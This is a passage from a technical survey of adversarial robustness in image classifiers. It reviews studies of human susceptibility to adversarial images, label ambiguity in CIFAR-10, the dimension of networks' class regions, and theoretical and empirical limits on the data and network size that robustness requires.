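| Gaziv and colleagues, any other category | 200 ms | L2, 30 | about 90% leave the original category |
| Gaziv and colleagues, chosen category | 200 ms | L2, 30 | 60% choose it, against 11% by chance |

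A budget of 30 is ten times the usual one for ImageNet and changes a typical pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, but it is well below 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures. Short viewing times don't seem to explain the effect, since results were similar between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

Forced choices can exaggerate such effects, because someone who sees a badly altered picture of a dog must choose something if there is no "don't know" button. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, studied earlier claims that people can guess how networks label adversarial images. Agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for which images and answers the experimenters had offered, and the remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Guessing could account for part of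 the 90% figure, but it is a less likely explanation for the 60%, because Gaziv and colleagues altered the same starting picture to resemble each of eight categories and people usually named the intended one.

### No gradient attack on a person

The strongest attacks on a network use its gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel value affects the network's output. Computing the gradient requires the network's internal weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. An experimenter could try to estimate a person's gradient by changing one value at a time and recording the person's answers. At one picture per second, a single pass through the 150,528 values would take 42 hours, and each effect would be far too small to detect in one answer.

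All the experiments above therefore used attacks designed on networks and relied on the effect carrying over to people. How well it carries over depends heavily on the network. In the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people at any budget up to 30. Perturbations of the same size from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a budget of 3 changed most of their answers. Testing only the ordinary network would have wrongly suggested that people are robust at 30. This difference between networks probably also explains why people made so few errors in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues, where a budget of 16/255 allows an L2 change of up to 28.

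The measured effects are therefore lower limits on human vulnerability, as Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that people still needed about twice the perturbation that a second adversarially trained network did. A better model of human vision might narrow that gap by finding smaller perturbations that still mislead people.

Only changes of less than half a brightness step per value are certain to be harmless, because they vanish when the picture is saved as an ordinary file. For changes between that size and the usual budgets, the evidence is that every attack tried so far has had little effect on people. The best attack of Gaziv and colleagues needed an L2 budget of about 9, three times the usual one, to make people name the chosen category 10% of the time.

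This evidence makes some uses of the 2018 theorems implausible. If photographs behaved like uniform points in the cube, nearly all of them would have a differently labelled image well within a distance of 3, and these network-guided attacks would probably have found some label changes that people noticed. The evidence doesn't refute a theorem that allows larger changes. The limit that Fawzi and colleagues calculated for generated CIFAR-10 pictures applies at 2.5% to 5.4% of the distance from all black to all white. For ImageNet pictures, a budget of 30 is 7.7% of that distance. People change their answers about most photographs at that size, so their behaviour doesn't contradict the generator theorem at the distances where its guarantee applies.

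### When the correct label changes

If people call an altered picture of a dog a cat, either the attack has fooled them or the picture now shows a cat. Elsayed and colleagues raise this question about their own experiment on hurried viewers. People with more time generally still gave the original label, so the researchers conclude that the attack had fooled the hurried viewers. This test doesn't work when people with unlimited time change their answer. Elsayed and colleagues note that an experiment on such people would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

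If people decide the correct label, a classifier makes a mistake when its label differs from theirs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to images that stay within the usual size limits but alter the label people give. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they slightly shifted and rotated training digits of other classes and chose the one that came closest to the test digit. They then made the test digit as similar to it as the limit allowed. They also made some alterations by hand. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

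| Change to the digit | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |

The standard budget for MNIST is 0.3, so at least a quarter of digits appear to have an altered version within it that people read as a different digit. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on those versions, so its robust accuracy, which is usually scored against the original labels, would be at most 74%. Madry's network scores 89.3%. If the hand-altered digits are typical, then for at least 15% of digits the network gives the original label to an altered image that people would label differently.

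The conflict is worse at 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but the answer it guarantees is often wrong for the altered digit. The network's answers matched the human labels on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by a person.

This also affects the argument from class separation, because a gap between the classes in a dataset doesn't guarantee that the nearest-class rule agrees with people in the space between them. By Yang and colleagues' measurements, the rule's labels on MNIST stay the same under L∞ changes of up to 0.368, but people label many digits differently after changes of 0.3. An altered 3 can look like a 5 without being close to any 5 in the dataset. The rule would still label it a 3, which is a mistake under the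 error-region definition.

A smaller budget avoids these cases but excludes many changes that people would ignore. Tramèr and colleagues show that the problem comes from the distance measure itself. If a distance always placed two images with the same human label closer together than two images with different labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need only one example of each class to label every image correctly. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the recognition task.

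The MNIST figures don't carry over directly to photographs, whose usual budgets are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, using L2 changes of 19 and 22, six or seven times the usual budget. At 4/255, the usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, changes probably rarely alter the label people give, since people made few errors at 16/255. This is less certain for CIFAR-10, because its pictures are so small that people disagree about some of them before any attack.

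### Errors on pictures that people disagree about

Zhang and Evans used that disagreement to revise the estimates of intrinsic robustness. They required the error region to contain pictures that people find ambiguous, in order to exclude regions that no reasonable classifier would have.

Their data came from CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that several people gave to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. For each picture they calculated

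label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if some other label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. More than 80% of the pictures score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also state that about 400 pictures score above 1.2, which is inconsistent with only about 200 scoring above 0.7.) The average is below 0.1 over the whole test set but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the pictures that leading robust networks got wrong, so networks tend to err where people disagree.

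They then repeated the search for slowly expanding regions, accepting only those with an average score of at least 0.17. The table gives the resulting estimates of the highest possible robust accuracy on held-out pictures at a target error rate of 5%.

| Budget | Any error region | Error regions scoring at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
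| L2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| L2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| L2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the condition lowers the estimate by less than two points, which for 8/255 is little more than the variation between repeated runs. The drop is large only for bigger budgets or higher error rates. Zhang and Evans emphasise the comparison at 8/255 with an error rate of 8%, where the estimate falls from 90% to 82%.

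The best network they considered had about that error rate and a robust accuracy of 66%. Of the 34 points it lost, 8 were ordinary errors, 2 came from concentration as the earlier searches measured it, and 8 came from the new condition. The other 16 were unexplained, and better training had recovered about half of them by 2024. These figures support Zhang and Evans's conclusion that ambiguous pictures matter more than concentration.

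The paper describes the 82% as an upper limit on robustness, but a better search could raise it, as searching with half-spaces did for the earlier L∞ estimates. The new search used unions of boxes and balls and was run on only 5,000 images.

The condition is also easy to meet, because it applies to the average over a region. If a region combines a half-space containing 6% of the pictures with the 2% that score above 0.7, its average is at least 0.175, even if people agree completely about everything in the half-space. The half-space would grow to roughly 7.5% at 8/255. For the limit to be as low as 82%, the ambiguous 2% would have to grow about fivefold, and nobody has measured whether it does.

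A simpler test suggests that ambiguity explains little of the vulnerability of actual networks. Zhang and Evans let one adversarially trained network skip the 2% of test pictures with scores above 0.7. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if attacks had succeeded on every skipped picture. So attacks had succeeded on nearly all the ambiguous pictures, but also on almost 40% of the rest, most of which people find easy to recognise.

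The earlier estimates still hold for the set of all classifiers with a given error rate. They are probably too generous for classifiers that make human-like mistakes, but the correction is small at the usual budgets and a 5% error rate.

CIFAR-10H also covers only the original test pictures. People may all agree about a photograph but disagree about a slightly altered copy, and the error-region theorems depend on the copy's label. Collecting human labels for altered pictures is expensive, and networks are a poor substitute. Zhang and Evans tried a standard method that uses a network's confidence to find mislabelled pictures. Over 30% of the pictures it flagged had a label uncertainty of zero, meaning that every person agreed with the official label.

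## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

People would decline to name most possible images, but an ordinary network cannot decline, and it may label pure static "cat" with over 90% confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, trace adversarial examples to this difference. Their explanation is based on the class region, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than on how the data are distributed, as in the 2018 theorems. They argue that this region extends in nearly every direction of the cube, so that a picture of anything else lies close to it.

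They call the class region a "perceptual manifold". They call its mismatch with human concepts "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If they are right, no network can become robust until its class regions have about as few dimensions as human concepts do.

### Sampling a class region

To find images in the region for "cat", Salvatore and colleagues start from static, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then change the pixels along the gradient that raises the network's probability for "cat" until it passes 0.9, resetting any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million such images per class.

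They measure the dimension of the collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the collection's principal components:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

PR equals d if the images vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. The second measure, like the one Pope and colleagues used on datasets, estimates dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, a fraction μ^(−d) of the images have a second-nearest neighbour more than μ times as far away as the nearest. Like Pope and colleagues' method, this measure tends to underestimate the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its values for networks as lower limits.

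| Network | PR of a class region | PR of photographs in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "cat" at 32 × 32 | 2,650 of 3,072 | 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 of 150,528 | about 20 |

The nearest-neighbour measure gives 21 for CIFAR-sized photographs of cats and at least 412 for CLIP's "cat" region. It gives about 150 for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with about 24 for photographs.

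CLIP matches pictures to written descriptions, so the researchers could also test a description that no picture fits, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". They found images that CLIP confidently matched to it. These looked like static, and so did the images they found for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the class regions of the more robust ones had lower dimension. The decline came late, as four of the networks show:

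| Robust accuracy (L∞, 8/255) | PR of class regions |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 |
| 43% | from 1,397 (dogs) to 3,016 (frogs) |
| 60% | 289 (horses), 307 (dogs) |
| 71% | 80 (deer), 133 (dogs), 140 (horses) |

The last two rows list only the classes in which some samples looked like the right animal, even though the search started from static. These classes had some of the lowest-dimensional regions in the most robust networks. Nearly all other samples looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues found the same downward trend on ImageNet, where they tested nine classes at a confidence threshold of 0.8 and measured dimension only by the participation ratio.

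### From dimension to distance

To explain why dimension should matter, they replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a randomly placed centre in a cube of D dimensions. The expected squared L2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the remaining directions and is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough.

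With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 509, so the distance is at least 22.6, about the distance between two random images of static. With d = 3,060, the first term is only 2, which by itself would give a distance of 1.4. The second term is zero only when R is at least 22.6. For an ellipsoid that varies as much as uniform static, R is about 16, so the second term adds 44 and the distance is 6.8, more than thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

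The measured distances follow the trend the formula predicts but differ in size. The average squared distance from static was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, above the formula's maximum of D/6, or 512. Part of that excess may come from the search, which isn't guaranteed to find the shortest route.

### What the dimension figures leave out

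Strictly speaking, every class region has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if an image scores 0.95, a small ball of images around it also scores above 0.9. The participation ratio therefore measures how evenly the sampled images spread across directions, not how many dimensions the region has.

PR also doesn't measure a region's size, since shrinking the region towards its centre leaves PR unchanged. The set of all images whose pixel values are between 0.5 and 1 has a PR of 3,072, the highest possible, yet it fills about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the cube and is typically at a distance of 11 from an image of static. So a high PR alone doesn't imply a large volume or a short distance.

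The measured PR also depends on where the search starts. A million images of unaltered static would have a measured PR of about 3,063, or about 131,000 at ImageNet size. (The true values are 3,072 and 150,528. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is biased when samples are few, and for static, N samples lower a true value of D to roughly D/(1 + D/N).) The figures reported for standard networks are nearly the same. Such a network accepts static as a cat after a very small change, so the collected images are still almost the original static. The reported 3,060 is therefore mostly a consequence of the finding that a small change is enough.

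A critical blog post reports that starting the search from plain colours instead gave a PR of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. These figures are no better as estimates of the region's dimension, as the post's author accepts. Plain colours differ in only three numbers, so the starting images varied little. But the experiment suggests that both measures depend heavily on where the search starts.

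Salvatore and colleagues address this objection for distance but not for dimension. They repeated the search for trucks, starting from photographs of other classes instead of static. The distances were slightly shorter, and networks whose truck region was far from static also had a truck region far from photographs.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers gives better evidence about dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a random flat slice of image space through a CIFAR-10 training image and searched it for an image that the network assigned to another class with at least 50% confidence. Two flat surfaces in a space of D dimensions generally meet once their dimensions add up to D, so subtracting the dimension of the smallest slice that reliably contains such an image from D gives an estimate of the dimension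 of that class's region. Slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so the estimate for each region is above 3,000 of the space's 3,072 dimensions. The result did not depend on the choice of starting images.

However, the slices don't show that the regions are close. Whether a slice hits a region depends on how large the region looks from the starting picture, and a large region far away can look the same size as a small one nearby.

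The comparison with people is also flawed because it sets a figure for photographs of cats (10) against one for everything the network accepts as a cat (3,060). People also accept line drawings of cats, cats obscured by heavy static and small cats surrounded by irrelevant clutter. Suppose someone shrinks a collection of cat photographs to 16 × 16 pixels and surrounds each with a frame of random static to fill 32 × 32. If the small pictures have a PR of 10 and a typical spread of pixel values, the framed ones have a PR of about 234. The blog post reports about 250 on both measures for images that people would still recognise, which matches the PR of the class regions of the most robust networks. The gap between people and standard networks is probably real, since people don't see cats in pure static, but nobody has measured its size.

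### Volume near photographs and elsewhere

The word "exponential" in the paper's title refers to volume, which Salvatore and colleagues infer from dimension. If a class region does have substantial volume, concentration of measure on the cube implies that most static is close to it. By the exact form of the cube bound, half of all possible images are within an L2 distance of 1.9 of a region with only a millionth of the cube's volume, and 99% are within 2.8. But as with Dai and Gifford's theorem, the remaining 1% could include every photograph, so volume alone doesn't explain why a small change can make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat.

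*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) argues that the adversarial volume must be very small, because otherwise adding random noise to an image a few times would produce an adversarial example. This argument is sound for the immediate surroundings of a photograph, but it is weak evidence about the class region as a whole. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that when the boundary is roughly flat, random noise in D dimensions typically has to be about √D times as long as the shortest adversarial change, which is a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10. If the nearest adversarial example is 0.1 away, noise would need a length of about 5.5 to have a fair chance of crossing the boundary. Noise of length 0.5 would almost never cross it, even if the region on the other side filled half the cube.

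The region a network assigns to a class could also be thin, with almost no volume, and still come close to every photograph, as a net of fine threads can pass near every point in a room. So the region's volume doesn't determine how much an attacker has to change a photograph to move it into that region.

### Whether lower dimension makes a network robust

The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't show that high dimension causes adversarial examples. Nobody changed the dimension of a class region while holding the rest of the training fixed, and none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without either change causing the other. It makes a network less responsive to faint noise-like changes, so small attacks on photographs are less effective. The search also has to alter static much more before the network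 assigns it to the class, so the samples keep less of the static's even spread.

The measured dimension of a class region can change without changing the network's robustness. Suppose an engineer adds a filter to a fragile network so that any input resembling static gets the output "don't know". The class regions lose nearly all their noisy members and their PR falls, but adversarial examples made from photographs still look like photographs, so they pass the filter and still fool the network. Now suppose the engineer makes a robust network label all static "cat" with complete confidence. The PR of its "cat" region rises to nearly 3,072, but its robust accuracy stays the same because the perturbation budget is too small to turn any photograph into static.

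This counts against the stronger claim of Salvatore and colleagues, that a network cannot be robust unless its class regions are lower-dimensional. A weaker claim could still be true, that the measured dimension is a useful sign of how robust a network is if it was trained in the usual ways.

Confidence may also account for some of the correlation. Robust ImageNet networks typically give correctly labelled photographs a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 85% or more. With the threshold at 80%, the measured region of a robust network therefore leaves out many photographs it labels correctly, and the search has to change static more to reach it. Dividing all of a network's output scores by the same constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence and shrink its class regions without changing any labels, so its robust accuracy would stay the same.

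The 2022 study by Fort and colleagues found a correlation in the opposite direction, though for a different kind of robustness. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. The dimension was also higher for wider networks and larger training sets. Training on randomly shuffled labels, which makes a network useless on new pictures, lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks, and their slices measure something different from the spread of a million samples, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a low dimension is evidently not a sign of a good classifier in general.

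A class region can have a lower dimension without resembling the photographs of that class. Salvatore and colleagues compared the directions in which each network's class regions vary most with those in which photographs of the same class vary most. Even for the most robust networks, the two sets of directions overlapped only slightly more than random ones would.

Robust networks disagree with people about object-like images as well as static. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used BigGAN to make 1,008 object-like images, each of which two robust ImageNet networks confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each choice matched exactly one of the two networks, so agreement had to average 50%, but a network that classified these images as people do would have matched their choices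 well over half the time. None of the four networks tested did, with agreement ranging from 48.6% to 51.3%. Participants agreed with the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time.

On the same images, 17 other robust networks agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these networks agreed with people more often. All 17 were near the top of a public ranking, so they cover a narrower range of robustness than the 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Nobody has measured both the dimension of class regions and agreement with people on the same set of networks.

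## The sample-size barrier

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, a training set of 50,000 pictures may contain too little information to find it. Ordinary accuracy requires less data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that the gap in data requirements can be large even when a nearly perfect robust classifier exists. Their main result holds for every training method and architecture, even with unlimited computing power.

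### Two Gaussian classes

Their main model has two classes and one template θ, a list of n numbers. A picture with label y = +1 or −1 is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The template has length √n, so a typical entry is about 1. The noise may be as large as a constant times n^(1/4), which for large n swamps the template in any single pixel value. Schmidt and colleagues prove three things about this model under L∞ attacks:

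- One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%.
- For a budget ε of up to 1/4, a constant times ε²√n examples are enough for a robust error of 1%. (Below a budget of ¼n^(−1/4), one is enough.)
- Suppose σ is a constant times n^(1/4) and the template's entries are random draws from a standard Gaussian. Then any algorithm that sees fewer than a constant times ε²√n / log n examples has an average robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/n).

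A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a robust error of ½. With too few training examples, a learning algorithm can do hardly any better.

An example at CIFAR-10 size, with n = 3,072, shows the gap. All sizes are in brightness steps. Template entries have a typical size of 13 and the noise has a standard deviation of 62, which together match the spread of real CIFAR-10 pixel values. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, the usual limit. The classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, after flipping the sign of those labelled −1.

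| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | practically zero | 80% |
| 10 | practically zero | 27% |
| 22 | practically zero | 1% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 51 steps. On a new picture, each pixel value still contributes 13², or about 170, towards the right answer on average. Over 3,072 values the errors in the weights largely cancel, so the total is right 99% of the time. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by moving every value 8 steps against the sign of its weight. This removes 8 × 51, or about 400, per pixel value, whether the weight came from the template or from noise. Averaging 22 examples shrinks the typical weight to 15 steps, so the attack removes only about 120 of the 170.

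Cleverer weights would help somewhat. With a random template, though, no algorithm could get its robust error below about 48% after one example, or down to 1% with fewer than about 12. At ImageNet's 150,528 pixel values, averaging would need about 80 examples if one example still gave 1% ordinary error and the budget kept its size relative to the template. (The full square-root growth sets in only at larger n.)

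The theorem establishes a rate of growth, but the constants in the published proofs are not useful at this size. One corollary gives 222 as a sufficient number of examples for n = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, but it assumes σ is at most 0.23, and with so little noise, one example is enough by the paper's more general theorem. The corresponding lower bound is less than one example.

The proof of the lower bound uses a single change that defeats every classifier. The best estimate of the template from the training examples is a shrunken version of their average. If no entry of that estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract it from every picture in one class and add it to every picture in the other. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples.

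That argument depends on the template being unpredictable. Schmidt and colleagues note that an algorithm with prior information about the template could need fewer examples, and photographs supply a lot of such information. If an algorithm knew that the template was constant across each 2 × 2 block of pixels, it could average its weights within blocks and need only 6 examples instead of 22. Schmidt and colleagues also say that the noise in real image data may be much lower than in the model. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on how training data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) complain that most of the theory uses simple artificial distributions of this kind.

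### Black and white pixels

A second model in the same paper behaves the same way for ordinary accuracy but has no sample-size barrier. Each pixel value is −1 or +1 and matches the class template slightly more than half the time. At n = 3,072, if values match 60% of the time, one example is enough to give an ordinary error of about 1%.

Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, on the order of ε²n / log n, and they stop working when the attacker's budget is larger. If 60% of pixel values agree with the template, even the exact template fails once the attacker can change each value by more than about 0.2, which is the template's average advantage per value.

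A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids both problems. It first rounds every value to −1 or +1, which undoes any adversarial change smaller than 1, and then applies the weights it learned from one example.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, by fixing the first layer of a network to act as a threshold. The network then needed far fewer training digits to become robust. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, even without adversarial training. It made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take the full range of values.

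"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" also reports experiments with networks trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images including the extra set, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, a network fitted the whole training set even under attack but had a robust accuracy of only 47% on test images. These experiments are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show whether the training data contained too little information or the training method used that information badly.

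### Data with a gap between the classes

The two Gaussian classes overlap in principle, but Yang and colleagues found a clear gap between classes in image datasets. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) asked whether the barrier remains when some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

Robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning when the gap between the classes is barely wide enough for the attack budget. For any learning algorithm and any number of examples N, there is a distribution in n dimensions on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times n/N. On the same distribution, the standard method of placing the boundary as far as possible from both classes has an ordinary error of at most a constant times 1/N. The robust learner may therefore need about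 n times as many examples to reach the same error. With a gap this narrow, almost any tilt of the boundary exposes some inputs to attack, and the learner can correct the tilt only by seeing examples close to the boundary.

If the classes are farther apart than that, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the dimension. Let γ be the amount by which the distance between the data and the boundary exceeds the budget, and let Δ be the greatest distance between any two inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust error is at most a constant times Δ²/(γ²N). Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed for the same bound, but adding pixels doesn't change that number if Δ and γ stay the same.

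The measured gaps in CIFAR-10 are several times the minimum, but this is weak evidence that photographs are in the easy case. The theorem is about linear classifiers, which do badly on the raw pixels of photographs. The gaps also reveal little about the underlying distribution, since a sample from Schmidt's model would look well separated too, like the constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues.

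### How large a network has to be

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study how many parameters a network needs to be robust, rather than how many training examples. If the classes are well enough separated, a network with roughly N × n parameters can classify all N training pictures correctly under every attack within the budget, where n is the number of input values per picture. For CIFAR-10 that is about 150 million parameters, no more than networks already in use have.

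Robustness on new pictures can require far larger networks. Their main theorem constructs two classes that are at least 2ε apart and that a flat boundary separates perfectly. Any network with a robust error below some constant still needs at least on the order of (1/2ε)^((n−1)/6) parameters, even if the attacker's perturbations are limited to a small fraction of ε. With ε at 8/255 and n at 3,072, that is about 10^615 parameters.

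The construction places points on a grid in all but one of the pixel values, with neighbouring points at least 2ε apart, and gives each point a random label. The last pixel value encodes the label by being slightly above or below one half. An ordinary classifier can use this value to label every point correctly. An attacker can erase this information with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to memorise the label of every grid point.

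The same grid gives an extreme sample-size barrier. The labels are random, so without the last value, no learner can predict the label of a point outside the training set. A robust learner would need to see a large share of about 10^3,600 points.

Photographs are very unlikely to have this structure, because people recognise a cat without needing a faint cue in one pixel. The theorem establishes that such classes exist, so a gap between classes, even with a simple accurate classifier, doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size can be robust. A milder version of the problem may still apply to photographs if they contain faint cues that are easy to learn and sturdier ones that are hard to learn. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that training then favours the easily fitted features and neglects the robust ones.

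Li and colleagues also consider data on a surface with intrinsic dimension k, where the exponent in their bounds depends mainly on k instead of n. The lower bound becomes (2ε√(n/k))^(−k/2), up to a constant, and its value for CIFAR-10 depends almost entirely on the estimate of k. With 2ε set to twice the usual budget, the nearest-neighbour estimate of k = 26 gives about 150 parameters, which is no obstacle. If k were twenty times larger, at 520, the bound would be about 10^212.

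The upper bound doesn't settle the question because it is at least 10^74 parameters for k = 26 and covers only attacks that stay on the data surface. Most adversarial examples that researchers find for trained networks appear to lie off that surface.

### Unlabelled and generated pictures

In 2019, several groups replied to Schmidt and colleagues that the extra examples don't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this case for the Gaussian model, where one labelled example gives a classifier that is right 99% of the time. If that classifier labels a couple of dozen new examples, averaging them all gives weights good enough to resist the attack, because the few wrong labels hardly affect the average.

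*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts. The first depends on whether the classifier is right about the original image, which takes labels to learn. The second depends on whether its answer stays the same under attack, which can be learned without labels.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled pictures to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, over 95% of the improvement expected from adding the same number of labelled pictures. Adding uncurated pictures from the web to the full dataset improved on the previous record by 4%.

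Unlabelled pictures make the theorem's requirement easier to meet, but the learner still needs about as many pictures in total. More data also does not always help. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that enlarging the training set can raise, lower, or first lower and then raise adversarially trained models' accuracy on unattacked pictures.

Later work replaced web pictures with generated ones, in sets of up to 50 million. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best network on 300 million different generated pictures, mixed with the originals. Another of their networks, trained only on generated pictures, had a robust accuracy of 71.7% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255.

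This counts against the view that CIFAR-10 is simply too small. A generator trained only on the 50,000 training pictures can't add information beyond what those pictures and its own design contain. If the original set had contained too little information for robust accuracy much above 47%, no number of generated pictures would have helped. Larger networks and better training methods account for some of the improvement since 2018. A generator's design may also carry useful assumptions about images, which is the kind of prior information that Schmidt and colleagues thought could get around their bound. Either way, much of the apparent data shortage arose because earlier training didn't make full use of the data.

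The CIFAR-10 results don't fit the Gaussian model well either. In the model, using 22 times as many examples cut the robust error from nearly 100% to 1%. On CIFAR-10, the robust error was still 26% with 6,000 times as many images.

### Scaling laws and the best results so far

Bartoldson and colleagues measured what more data and larger networks buy. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million pictures from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

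loss = A/P^α + B/N^β + E,

where P is the number of parameters, N is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures match real ones. With good generators, the best use of extra computing power is to increase P and N at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase goes on roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the pictures.

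By this measure, earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they had been trained on. Using the same computing power as the previous leading method but more training images, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. At this level, the number of images mattered more than network capacity, the subject of Li and colleagues' theorems.

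Their largest run reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses for its rankings. Its ordinary accuracy was 93.68%. The AutoAttack result was the record for CIFAR-10 when they published it in 2024, but it may no longer be the record in late 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, and the newest dates from 2024. This may mean that progress has slowed or only that fewer people submit their models. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the networks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* had reached about 57% by 2023.

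The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. People may do no better, since three members of the research team averaged the equivalent of 90% on the attacked images, some of which no longer showed the labelled object. The prediction is a long extrapolation from one family of networks and one training method. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the best network used.

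A ceiling at 90% would not explain why networks stopped at 74%. Of the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best network got wrong, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 1,902 still showed the right object clearly enough to count. Data quality also explains part of the shortfall. With one of the best generators they tried, the fitted value of E was 0.56, against 0.48 for perfect pictures, so even unlimited pictures from that generator would leave a network short of the predicted limit. It therefore seems that, up to 2024, data held accuracy on CIFAR-10 well below any ceiling that the pictures themselves impose, and that researchers were easing this limit only with steeply increasing resources.

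## The computational barrier

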